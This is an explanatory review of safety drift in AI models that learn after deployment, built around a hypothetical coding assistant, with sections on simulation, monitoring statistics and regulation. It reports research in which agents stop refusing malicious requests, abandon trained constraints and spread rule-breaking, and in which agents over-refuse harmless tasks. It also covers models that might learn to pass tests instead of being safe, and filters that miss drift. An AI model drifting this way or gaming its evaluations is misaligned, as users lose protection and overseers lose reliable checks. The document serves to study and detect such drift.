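An agent can also become less safe by changing its procedure. In another of their experiments, software spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to organise Qwen2.5-72B's work on programming problems. The resulting procedure had the model write three answers, then combine them or pick the best. With this procedure, the model's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed malicious program was often the most harmful.

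*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) tested agents that were rewarded for breaking constraints they had learned in training. Agents that followed the constraints at first quickly abandoned them, and in groups, the rule-breaking spread by imitation. The researchers deliberately set the rewards against the training, so the result applies most directly to products where live feedback also rewards breaking the rules.

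### When behaviour stayed stable or improved

Drift depends heavily on the update rule. In the experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, an assistant that used only its most recent interactions had a roughly constant violation rate, often between 10 and 20 per cent, however long it ran. The rate rose over time for assistants that searched their whole history. But a short memory makes an assistant less useful, because it cannot use a customer's requests from last month.

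The records an agent stores also affect how its behavior changes. Zhao and colleagues gave agents a mixture of harmless and harmful tasks and controlled which records the agents kept. The success rate of attacks rose much less when the memory included refusals of harmful requests, even if it also included harmful tasks that the agent had completed. But the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often. A team that tracked only safety would have missed this decline.

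Simple instructions can undo part of the change. When Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. Instructions may help less when the memory contains false information. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests agents with misleading memories and biased feedback, found that fixed safety prompts did not protect the agents adequately.

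An update rule can also make an agent safer if engineers design it to. *SafeEvolve* (2026) uses an agent's experience to update both its parameters and the software around it, with safety as an explicit goal. The agent became safer in tests of unsafe tool use and of malicious instructions hidden in its surroundings, and it remained as good at harmless tasks.

Training a model only for ability does not always make it less safe. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved models' reasoning without reducing their safety when the reward came from answers a computer could check. Absolute Zero uses the same kind of reward, yet its models became less safe, so a team can't assume that a checkable reward will prevent drift. The difference may come from the starting models or from the problems that Absolute Zero's models generated for their own training.

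## Simulating the learning before release

Engineers could look for drift before release by letting a model learn in a simulation and testing it as it changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose this for general-purpose AI systems in a position paper, which reports no experiments. They want evaluators to study a system's "trajectory", the path its behaviour takes as it learns.

### The procedure

Applied to CodeBot, the procedure would look roughly like this:

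1. Engineers make many copies of the January checkpoint and put each in its own sandbox, a closed test environment.
2. Each copy works through many sessions with simulated programmers and updates itself exactly as it would after release.
3. At regular intervals, the engineers switch off learning and test what the copy can do and what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses requests for malware.
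4. They switch learning back on and continue.
5. They use the records from all the copies to train a forecaster.

Learning has to be off during the tests, because otherwise the copy would also learn from the test questions.

Engineers can write the inputs for a copy of the model in advance, which lets them try particular conditions or attacks. But a fixed script doesn't respond to what the model does, a weakness it shares with walk-forward tests of trading strategies. Simulated users do respond, and a sandbox can also let an agent choose its own next task, although an agent that recognises the sandbox may choose differently than it would after release.

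Each training example for the forecaster combines a copy's state at one moment, the interactions that followed and the next test result. After release, engineers give the forecaster the state of a live copy and the interactions they expect, and it predicts, for example, whether the refusal rate will fall below a limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues also want the forecaster to estimate its uncertainty and warn engineers when a copy becomes harder to predict.

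### Mapping what could happen and forecasting one copy

The sandbox runs show how the system could change and how likely each outcome is. For example, 8 of 100 copies might stop refusing malware requests after six months with ordinary programmers. That result would help a company decide whether to release CodeBot with this update rule, but it would not predict which customers' copies will stop refusing.

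A forecast predicts how one deployed copy will behave, given its experience so far. It might show that one bank's copy will probably stop refusing within a month, which gives engineers time to intervene. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the map more important for drift in ordinary use and the forecast more important for deliberate manipulation, because an attacker can choose inputs that ordinary users would never produce.

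### Small differences that grow

A forecaster works only if copies of the model with similar states and experiences later behave similarly. Weather forecasters know the governing equations well but can't predict far ahead, because differences too small to measure grow exponentially. Pacchiardi and colleagues think the same may happen in learning systems.

The update rule and users' responses determine whether differences grow. In the earlier example of a bank whose predictions cause extra defaults, each refit multiplies the difference between two copies' predictions by s. If the predictions start 1 default per 1,000 apart, after ten refits they are 0.001 apart when s is 0.5 and 6.2 apart when s is 1.2. When s is 1.2, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 13 refits at the same accuracy.

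Rules that shrink such differences are called contractive, and the paper recommends that developers look for them. Engineers can demonstrate sensitivity with one pair of copies that diverge, but they can't rule it out in untested conditions, however many pairs they find that don't diverge.

### Several possible end states

A learning system may also have several "attractors", patterns of behaviour that it moves towards and then keeps. Even if every simulated copy settles into a harmless pattern, a live copy with different early experiences could settle into a harmful one.

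Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this. CodeBot could behave similarly if two libraries were equally good and each accepted suggestion made CodeBot more likely to suggest the same library again.

The first two draws are both red with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, both black with probability 1/3, and one of each with probability 1/3. However many draws there are, every possible number of reds is equally likely, so the final share of red is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Yet the share settles down within each run. One simulation might settle at 0.8 and look dependable, but that doesn't help predict where the live urn will settle.

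More simulations would reveal the full range of outcomes, but the forecast for the live urn would still be 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Watching the live urn helps far more. If half of its first 98 draws are red, it holds 50 balls of each colour, and the next draw can change the share by only about half a percentage point. The forecast is still 0.5, but its standard deviation is now:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 101) ≈ 0.05

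Engineers therefore learn more from early live observation than from another simulation. Simulations still help someone who doesn't know the urn's rule, because many runs would show how closely the share after 98 draws predicts the final share. The proposed forecaster would learn relationships of this kind.

Early observation is less helpful when behaviour changes late, as it did in the customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues tested.

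### How many runs engineers need

Suppose engineers simulate 60 copies of the model and none fails. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^60, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.05. At 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate could therefore still be about 5 per cent. If a chatbot keeps a separate memory for each of a million users, that rate would give about 50,000 of them a copy that fails.

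The number of runs needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate engineers want to rule out. Ruling out 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a failure, and ruling out 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. With 4,000 interactions per run, as in the simulated offices of Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 3,000 runs would take 12 million interactions, not counting the tests.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that live conditions resemble the simulated ones. If the same language model plays every programmer and never objects to insecure code, all 3,000 runs will share that error.

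### How closely simulated users resemble people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. They then had people play the customer in 18 tasks, chosen so that the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50 per cent. The agent's success rate with American participants was 45.2 per cent.

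The overall rates look fairly close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Within each level of difficulty, the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people differed by 15.1 percentage points on average. On tasks where the agent had failed all five times with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with people. Chance explains some of the improvement on the failed tasks, because tasks selected for five failures in a row would probably go better in any repeat. The average difference was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7).

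*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. Most simulators made the agent's job easier by giving more information at once and pushing back less. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The human participants were also playing a role, so they may have differed from real customers.

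For a model that learns, errors in the simulated users' ratings matter as much as errors in their messages. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated conversation quality more generously than people did, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. A copy of CodeBot trained on such ratings would receive fewer complaints than it would after release. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out a more basic limit, that simulated trust or distress does not establish that people would feel the same. Sandbox results would therefore be weak evidence about whether users would welcome a model that flatters them.

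Simulated users can be adequate for narrow tasks. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a robot-control agent could ask its user for help identifying an object. It completed 29 of 50 tasks with a simulated user and 27 with a real person, even though the simulator's answers averaged 30.2 words and the person's 4.3. But a test of 50 tasks could easily miss a moderate difference.

### What a model learns from simulated users

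The model also has to learn roughly the same things in a sandbox as it would from real users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small language model in the same way, except that each practised with a different simulated user. Then 283 people compared the resulting assistants.

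One simulated user was an ordinary language model told to act as a user. The assistant trained with it earned higher scores in training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Engineers relying on that simulation would have predicted an improvement that people did not see. When the simulated user was a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, people preferred the resulting assistant 58.1 per cent of the time. The study did not train an assistant on live users, so it can't show whether either simulation led to the same behaviour as real use would.

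Fine-tuning on real messages doesn't always produce a better simulator. UserLM-8B, whose method Suh and colleagues followed, scored only 62.0 on the similarity index of Zhou, Sun and colleagues. Zhou's group suspects that the model had trouble following the complicated customer-service instructions.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that an assistant could learn useful ways of asking questions from imperfect simulated users and apply them with people. But the participants answered fewer of the trained assistant's questions, a change the simulation of impatient users was not designed to capture.

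Engineers need a way to detect a bad simulator before they rely on it. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as approving broken work or forgetting a requirement. Three earlier sets of checks each caught five or six. The researchers' own set caught all ten, though they had chosen both the faults and the checks. But even their new measures of group behaviour did no better than chance at identifying groups in which up to half of the simulated users approved broken work. Missing this fault would be serious in a simulation of CodeBot, because CodeBot trains on the code that programmers accept.

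Most of this evidence comes from single conversations or projects. A six-month simulation would also need users whose habits change as they discover what CodeBot will do.

### First attempts to follow agents as they learn

Some experiments on drift already carry out parts of the procedure. Shao et al. and Al-Tawaha et al. both tested agents at intervals as their memories grew, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) compares how often agents respond unsafely with and without accumulated memories. Records like these could help train a forecaster, but a few runs would not be enough.

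Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, follow agents through sequences of related problems in six fields. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table and column names. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. To separate learning from existing ability, the researchers also run each agent without its earlier experience and calculate:

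gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 per cent. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, gained 25.4 per cent on average. Dedicated memory systems generally did worse, and one of them, ACE, gained only 8.6 per cent. Agents often kept early beliefs even after feedback showed they were wrong, which is some evidence that early experience can have a lasting effect.

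Asawa and colleagues average five runs, which may present the problems in different orders, whereas *Continual Learning Exam* gives every system the same order. But engineers mapping the possible outcomes would need to know how far apart the runs ended, and an average doesn't show that. Their benchmark also measures performance, not safety. *MemoryBench* (2025) is closer to the proposed sandbox in one respect: its feedback comes from simulated users, who reply in words, take actions in the interface and give a satisfaction score.

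The forecaster is less developed. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early example by Bigelow and colleagues, who used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context window. Forecasting months of changes to memory or parameters is a much larger task.

### Objections to the proposal

Pacchiardi and colleagues expect existing filters to remain useful against clearly harmful outputs, such as malware, as a model changes, but to miss some new abilities and tendencies or catch them too late. They also point out that engineers calibrate monitors on the released model. Their case that filters are not enough is convincing for harm that is hard to recognise in a single output, such as a subtle weakness in otherwise good code. It is less convincing for obvious harm, because they give no figures for how much worse filters become as a model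 learns. Engineers could measure this by running one filter on the outputs of copies of the model saved at different points as it learns in a sandbox.

Another objection is that stress tests already cover the problem. Before a release, evaluators try to provoke harmful behaviour and may fine-tune a model to see what it could become. The paper agrees that the aim is similar but argues that these tests don't use information about how people will use a particular deployed copy. The objection has some force for finding the worst case, because deliberately training CodeBot to be harmful may take far fewer resources than simulating months of use. But that training would not show how likely ordinary use is to make CodeBot harmful, or whether a particular live copy is becoming harmful.

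Researchers who study algorithms that learn a series of well-defined tasks can test them after every step. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that testing after every step is impossible for a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user. They are right about a chatbot with millions of separate memories, but their argument is weaker for a single shared model. Cursor already runs several benchmarks on each new checkpoint of Composer, although these cover only a small part of what the model can do.

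The usual tests of learning algorithms have another weakness. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, criticise researchers for tuning an algorithm's settings over the same length of time for which they report its results, such as 200 million frames of an Atari game. Before release, CodeBot's engineers can't try different settings on the next six months of live use.

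## When to retest a model that has changed since its evaluation

CodeBot's engineers can't observe its next six months of learning before release, so they have to keep testing it afterwards. They could test every checkpoint before it serves users, test the live model on a schedule, or test it when a monitor signals a change.

### Before every release, on a schedule or after an alarm

Only the first policy can stop a bad update before it reaches users. Its cost depends on how often the model changes. Suppose a full evaluation of CodeBot costs £2,000 and takes two days, partly because security experts have to try to misuse it. If CodeBot updates every five hours, as Cursor's Composer can, it produces 144 checkpoints in 30 days, and evaluating them all would cost £288,000. Each checkpoint would also reach users two days late, so CodeBot would be learning from reactions to a version about ten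 updates old. Engineers are more likely to give each checkpoint a short automatic test, which will miss any fault it wasn't designed to detect.

If an assistant keeps a separate memory for each user, engineers can test only a sample of those memories. They could also screen each note before the assistant stores it, but agents have become less safe after storing only records of harmless tasks.

Each weekly evaluation of CodeBot would cost £2,000. A fault that appears at a random moment would affect users for an average of three and a half days before the next evaluation began, and for two more before the results came in. By then, CodeBot would be about ten updates newer than the version the experts had tested. Scheduling tests by how much the model has learned makes more sense than scheduling them by the calendar, because a heavily used copy may learn more in a day than a rarely used one does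 in a month.

A monitor grades a sample of live conversations, so it measures real use and costs little to run. But it detects a problem only after users have encountered it, and it can't detect an ability that nobody has used yet. For example, CodeBot could become much better at breaking into software, and its live record wouldn't show this until somebody asked it to break into something. Engineers therefore need scheduled tests of dangerous abilities even with a good monitor. A reasonable plan is to run a short test on every checkpoint and a full evaluation after a set amount of learning, with an extra evaluation whenever the monitor raises an alarm.

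### What a rollback requires

A bad test result is useful only if engineers can act on it. To roll CodeBot back, they need a saved checkpoint that passed its tests, including its stored memory and standing instructions. They must also check that the checkpoint still works with current tools and requests, because an old version can be dangerous in new conditions, as happened at Knight Capital.

The restored model will then start learning again, and if it gets the same user reactions and the same update rule, it may well go wrong in the same way. Engineers should pause learning until they have found the cause and either removed the data or changed the rule. When Composer learned to avoid risky edits, for instance, Cursor changed the reward.

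If engineers roll back an assistant's memory of a user to last week's copy, the assistant loses everything the user has told it since. It also regains anything the user has asked it to forget in that time, so engineers need a record of those requests and must apply them again.

### Decline through successive approvals

Suppose the January version of CodeBot scores 90 per cent on a test of secure coding, and each update lowers the score by 0.05 points. If a checkpoint passes when it scores no more than 0.5 points below its predecessor, every checkpoint will pass, even though CodeBot will have lost 7.2 points after 144 updates in 30 days. If engineers instead compare each checkpoint with the January version, the eleventh will fail, after about two days.

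Medical researchers call this kind of decline "bio-creep". A drug can win approval by being not much worse than an existing drug, and the next drug by being not much worse than that one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process with diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick people the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one improved.

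In one simulation, a manufacturer proposed updates that each made one of two measures 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which measure got worse. Each update looked like an acceptable trade, but any two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the software's average sensitivity at the end under four approval rules.

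| Rule for approving an update | Steady decline | Improvement, then alternation |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 |

Comparing only with the latest version allowed bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing only with the original worked badly in the second, because software that had improved could then lose most of the gain and still be acceptable. Comparing with every approved version worked well in both. CodeBot's engineers could get much of this protection by comparing each checkpoint with the original and the best version so far.

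The stricter rule, which checks every approved version, also delays good updates. When the manufacturer simply retrained its model on more and more data, this rule gave an average sensitivity of 0.825 over the whole period, compared with 0.922 from approving everything. The rule also assumes that the better of two versions stays better. In a simulation where the ranking kept changing, its average sensitivity was 0.687, below the 0.712 from never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem, because patients and medical practice change over time.

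Feng, Emerson and Simon also found that none of their automatic rules could limit errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggest that human experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. A model that updates every five hours would need such reviews far more often.

All these comparisons depend on how precisely engineers can measure a change. Suppose they want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true loss of 0.5 points from CodeBot's 90 per cent, and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the two versions attempt different tasks, each version needs about 44,000 tasks. If both attempt the same tasks and their results differ on only 2 per cent of them, about 5,000 tasks are enough. Detecting a loss of 0.05 points would take 100 times as many tasks at the same rate of disagreement. A decline over ten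 updates is much easier to measure than a decline from one, which is another reason to compare with the original.

### How many conversations it takes to detect a rare behaviour

Rare misbehaviour takes far more data. To detect an increase from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂, with the same 80 per cent chance of success and 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, engineers need roughly this many graded conversations with each version:

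n = 6.2 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Original rate per 100,000 | Increase to detect | Graded conversations with each version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Doubling | 18,500 |
| 10 | Doubling | 185,000 |
| 10 | By half | 620,000 |
| 1 | Doubling | 1,850,000 |

Detecting a doubling from 10 cases per 100,000 conversations at each of CodeBot's 144 monthly checkpoints would take more than 26 million graded conversations with the new checkpoints alone. Many real rates are lower. Williams and colleagues found between 0.1 and 110 cases per 100,000 replies for the kinds of disallowed content they compared across GPT-5 models. At the lowest rate, detecting a doubling would take about 18.5 million conversations with each version.

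Ruling out a new kind of misbehaviour also takes a lot of data. With about 700,000 live conversations, Williams and colleagues could rule out only behaviours more common than 2.9 in 100,000. They assumed that their audit would notice any behaviour with at least ten cases. At a rate of 2.9 in 100,000, they would expect 20 cases, and the chance of seeing fewer than ten would be about 0.5 per cent. Allowing for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour raised the total risk of missing one to 5 per cent. If the audit needs more than ten cases to notice a behaviour, the true limit is higher.

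Engineers can pool a week's conversations from all the live checkpoints and compare them with the original's, although this will hide a fault that lasted only a few hours. They can also use prompts chosen to provoke failures. If CodeBot fails on 5 per cent of these, about 340 prompts per version are enough to detect a doubling of that rate. Such prompts poorly predict how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, but engineers deciding whether to retest need to know only that something has changed. Testing with these prompts would still miss a change that appears only in ordinary conversations.

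### A monitor that engineers can check at any time

The sample sizes above assume that engineers fix the number of conversations in advance and test once. In live monitoring, they will want to check the results every day. If they run an ordinary test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate ten times as the data build up, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to nearly 20 per cent.

They can avoid this by keeping a running score. Suppose the normal rate of some misbehaviour is 10 per 100,000 conversations and they want to know if it has doubled. The score starts at 1. After each graded conversation, they multiply it by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result if the rate has doubled, divided by its probability if the rate is normal. A conversation with the misbehaviour multiplies the score by 2, and one without it multiplies the score by 0.9998/0.9999, slightly less than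 1.

If the rate is normal, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.0001 × 2 + 0.9999 × (0.9998 / 0.9999) = 1

The score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't borrow has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20, since a higher chance would mean the game was in the gambler's favour. If engineers raise an alarm when the score reaches 1/α, the chance of a false alarm is at most α, no matter how often they check. A threshold of 20, for example, keeps that chance to at most 5 per cent.

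After 100,000 conversations, the score is about 0.05 if there were 10 cases of misbehaviour and about 48, well above the limit, if there were 20. If the rate has doubled from the start, the alarm comes after a little over 80,000 conversations on average.

A later change takes longer to detect, because the score falls while nothing is wrong. After 300,000 normal conversations, the score would typically be about 0.0001, and a doubling then would take more than 300,000 further conversations to raise an alarm. A common remedy, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, stops the score from falling below its starting value. However, a monitor that restarts this way will eventually raise a false alarm, so engineers have to set its alarm limit by how often they can tolerate one.

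The score can also rise when the model has not changed. In this example, it tends to rise whenever the true rate is above about 14.4 per 100,000, even if the only change is in what users ask for. This is a practical problem because the misbehaviour rates of OpenAI's models often varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next.

### Delayed outcomes and outcomes that the model influences

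Monitoring a model requires knowing what happened after each of its answers, which may take a long time to find out. Feng, Emerson and Simon give the example of a blood test for cancer whose makers were checking its results against diagnoses made within 30 months. If somebody takes a month to find a weakness in CodeBot's code, CodeBot will have had 144 updates by then. The finding provides some evidence about the version that wrote the code, but little about the current one.

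The model may also change the outcome it predicts. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) discusses a hospital system that estimates how likely each patient would be to develop septic shock without extra treatment. When it predicts a high risk, doctors tend to give antibiotics sooner. If the patient then recovers, a correct warning looks like a mistake in the records.

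If engineers count only the patients who received no extra treatment, most of them will have had low predicted risks, and the mix will change as doctors come to trust the system more. That change can cause a false alarm or hide a real decline. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues therefore compare untreated patients who had the same predicted risk. For example, if 20 per cent of those with a predicted risk of 20 per cent used to fall ill, engineers check whether that is still true. This works if the doctors' decisions depend only on information in the records, or if any other influence distorts the results by a constant amount. But if doctors come to treat nearly everyone the system flags, few high-risk patients remain for the comparison, and engineers may take longer to detect a decline.

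The method also requires engineers to keep the monitoring data separate from the data used to update the model. Otherwise, the same outcome could both change the model and count as evidence about it, which would invalidate the statistics.

### Keeping some users on the original model

Engineers can measure the drift gap continuously by keeping a frozen copy of the original model and randomly assigning some users to it. Changes in what users ask for then affect both groups, and delayed outcomes arrive equally late for both, so the comparison stays fair.

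The running score works here too. Suppose the two groups are the same size. If learning has made no difference, the next case of misbehaviour is equally likely to come from either group. If learning has doubled the rate, the chance that it comes from the learning model is two-thirds. Engineers therefore multiply the score by 4/3 for each case from the learning model and by 2/3 for each case from the original, and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. If the original misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, detecting a doubling would take about 180,000 conversations in each group.

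Few companies would keep half their users on an old model. If only 1 per cent stay on it and the multipliers are adjusted to suit, that group must have about 100,000 conversations. A service with a million conversations a day would need ten days to reach that number, and CodeBot would update 48 times in that time.

If engineers compare the groups by how much code programmers accept, CodeBot may seem better only because it trains on acceptance. Engineers should also compare the groups on something CodeBot does not train on, such as security scan results.

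The original model may become less accurate as the world changes, even if the model itself does not. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues applied their monitor to a program that predicts nausea after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the unchanged version's predicted risks no longer matched what happened, so the monitor raised an alarm, while a version that engineers kept retraining remained accurate. A difference between the two groups is therefore a reason to investigate, but not always a reason to restore the original.

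### The Oxford proposals

Barez's post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which introduced CodeBot, suggests four ways to regulate models that learn after release. The first is a drift limit, which would require a developer to keep its model within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. Exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a retest. The limit is hard to set because a small change to a model's parameters can alter an important behaviour, while a large one may alter very little. Comparing test scores is better, although they miss changes in behaviour that the tests don't measure.

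The second is a detailed log of what the model learned from use, so investigators can trace a fault. Engineers need much of this information for a rollback anyway. But the log may have to contain users' conversations, which creates a privacy risk.

Barez also proposes separating the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour from the parts that learn. He acknowledges that current models have no such barrier between parameters. Products that learn only through stored memory already come close to this design, and the experiments on agents with harmless memories suggest that separation isn't enough, though it would make a rollback easier.

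Barez's last proposal is continuous certification, in which regulators can see how a model is behaving in real time instead of approving it once. Auditors would need continuing access to the model's training data, updates and current parameters. This is the most demanding of his four proposals, and he says none of them is fully developed.

He also warns that the model could learn from frequent tests how to pass them instead of how to be safe. Switching learning off during tests, as in the sandbox runs, stops the model from learning from them directly, but the tests can still influence it through the engineers' choices. If a bad checkpoint has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the engineers respond to each failure with adjustments that don't help, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 attempts will pass. A second set of tests that plays no part in approving checkpoints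 would help to expose a checkpoint that passed by luck.

Engineers could also check the model's internal workings after each update. If researchers knew which internal features made CodeBot refuse requests, engineers could confirm that those features were still present without trying thousands of prompts. Barez thinks this could reveal damage before behaviour changes, but researchers do not yet have mature methods for tracking these features as a model learns.

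### American and European rules on systems that change after approval

Medical regulators have already had to decide which changes need a new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved only fixed algorithms and reviewed each significant update separately. It now also accepts a "predetermined change control plan", in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell a device. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from 18 August 2025 and follows a version from 4 December 2024, according to the National Law Review.

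A manufacturer's plan describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan exactly (Ballard Spahr, *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices*, 2025). The plan can cover automatic changes as well as those made by people. But *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the 2024 version of the guidance called for a limited number of changes, each specific enough for the manufacturer to test. The manufacturer of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans could meet this standard by retraining it every month and releasing the new version only if it still found a set share of strokes. It is much harder to describe in advance everything a general assistant might learn from its users.

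The FDA's rules also affect bio-creep. Many devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer compares its device with one already on sale. RAPS (2024), a professional body for regulatory staff, quotes the FDA as saying that if the older device has been changed under a plan, the manufacturer must use the version from before those changes. Planned changes therefore can't lower the standard for the next application. But once the FDA has cleared the changed device in a later application, it can serve as the comparison for other devices, so the standard could still fall, more slowly, through successive clearances.

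The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. A provider must put such a system through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes in a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. *Article 43.4*, an unofficial copy of the provision on myctrl.tools, adds that the technical documentation must include these changes.

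These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and is in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission's guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation in June, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a regulatory think tank.

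Both systems let a company get approval for later learning in advance, but the American guidance is more specific about what a plan should contain. The European provision does not specify how wide a range of changes a provider may determine in advance, so, as CERRE points out, providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. CERRE treats even routine retraining as a grey area. For example, recruitment software retrained on the past year's applications may become less accurate for some groups of applicants. The European rules on trading algorithms leave a similar question open because they set no numerical threshold for a substantial update.

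A changed model can also pass its own test and still cause harm elsewhere. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate the risks of surgery and a second to decide when to warn nurses about a patient. The first program's maker improves its estimates under an approved plan. The second program hasn't changed, but the risk scores it receives no longer mean what they did when its maker tested it, so its warnings may get worse. Engineers should therefore retest the programs that depend on a model's output as well as the model itself.

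These rules fit general-purpose systems poorly because, as CERRE observes, such systems usually have no original conformity assessment to compare a later version with. It is unclear whether any frontier developer's safety framework includes a retest trigger for continuous learning. Barez wrote in January 2026 that triggers for re-evaluation did not exist in mature form, but he was describing the field as a whole and did not review each company's policy. Cursor tests each checkpoint of Composer for significant regressions before releasing it, though Jackson and colleagues do not say whether those tests cover dangerous abilities.
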